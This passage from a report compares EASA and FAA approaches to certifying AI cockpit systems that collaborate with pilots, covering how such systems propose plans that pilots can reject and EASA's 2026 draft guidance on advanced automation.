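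| Shared understanding of the situation | No separate objective | The system should support it |
| Proposing a better plan | No separate objective, and pilots should not expect to negotiate | The system should argue for the plan and handle a refusal |

EASA would give the developer of a collaborating system a list of abilities to demonstrate. The FAA would start from its general rule that a system must perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. If that function included proposing better plans, the developer would have to show that the proposals were good and that pilots could reject them. Both regulators could end up requiring much the same evidence, but the developer would learn what the FAA wanted through discussions about that one project. The FAA's language could also discourage developers from giving a system this function at all, which would affect cockpits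 more than any difference in the evidence required.

Neither document is binding law, and EASA's position may still change. The European Cockpit Association has warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, which is closer to the FAA's view than to EASA's. In its summary of the levels for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) calls the middle level "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" rather than "teaming". It also writes that putting a human in the loop isn't enough, and suggests that regulators check whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A developer could answer that question with the evidence for the interaction claim, whether the regulator calls the machine a tool or a partner.

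In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which the user may be far away or absent. Developers of aircraft with this automation will face the same problem as makers of driverless taxis, and will have to account for everything that a pilot on board used to notice and correct.
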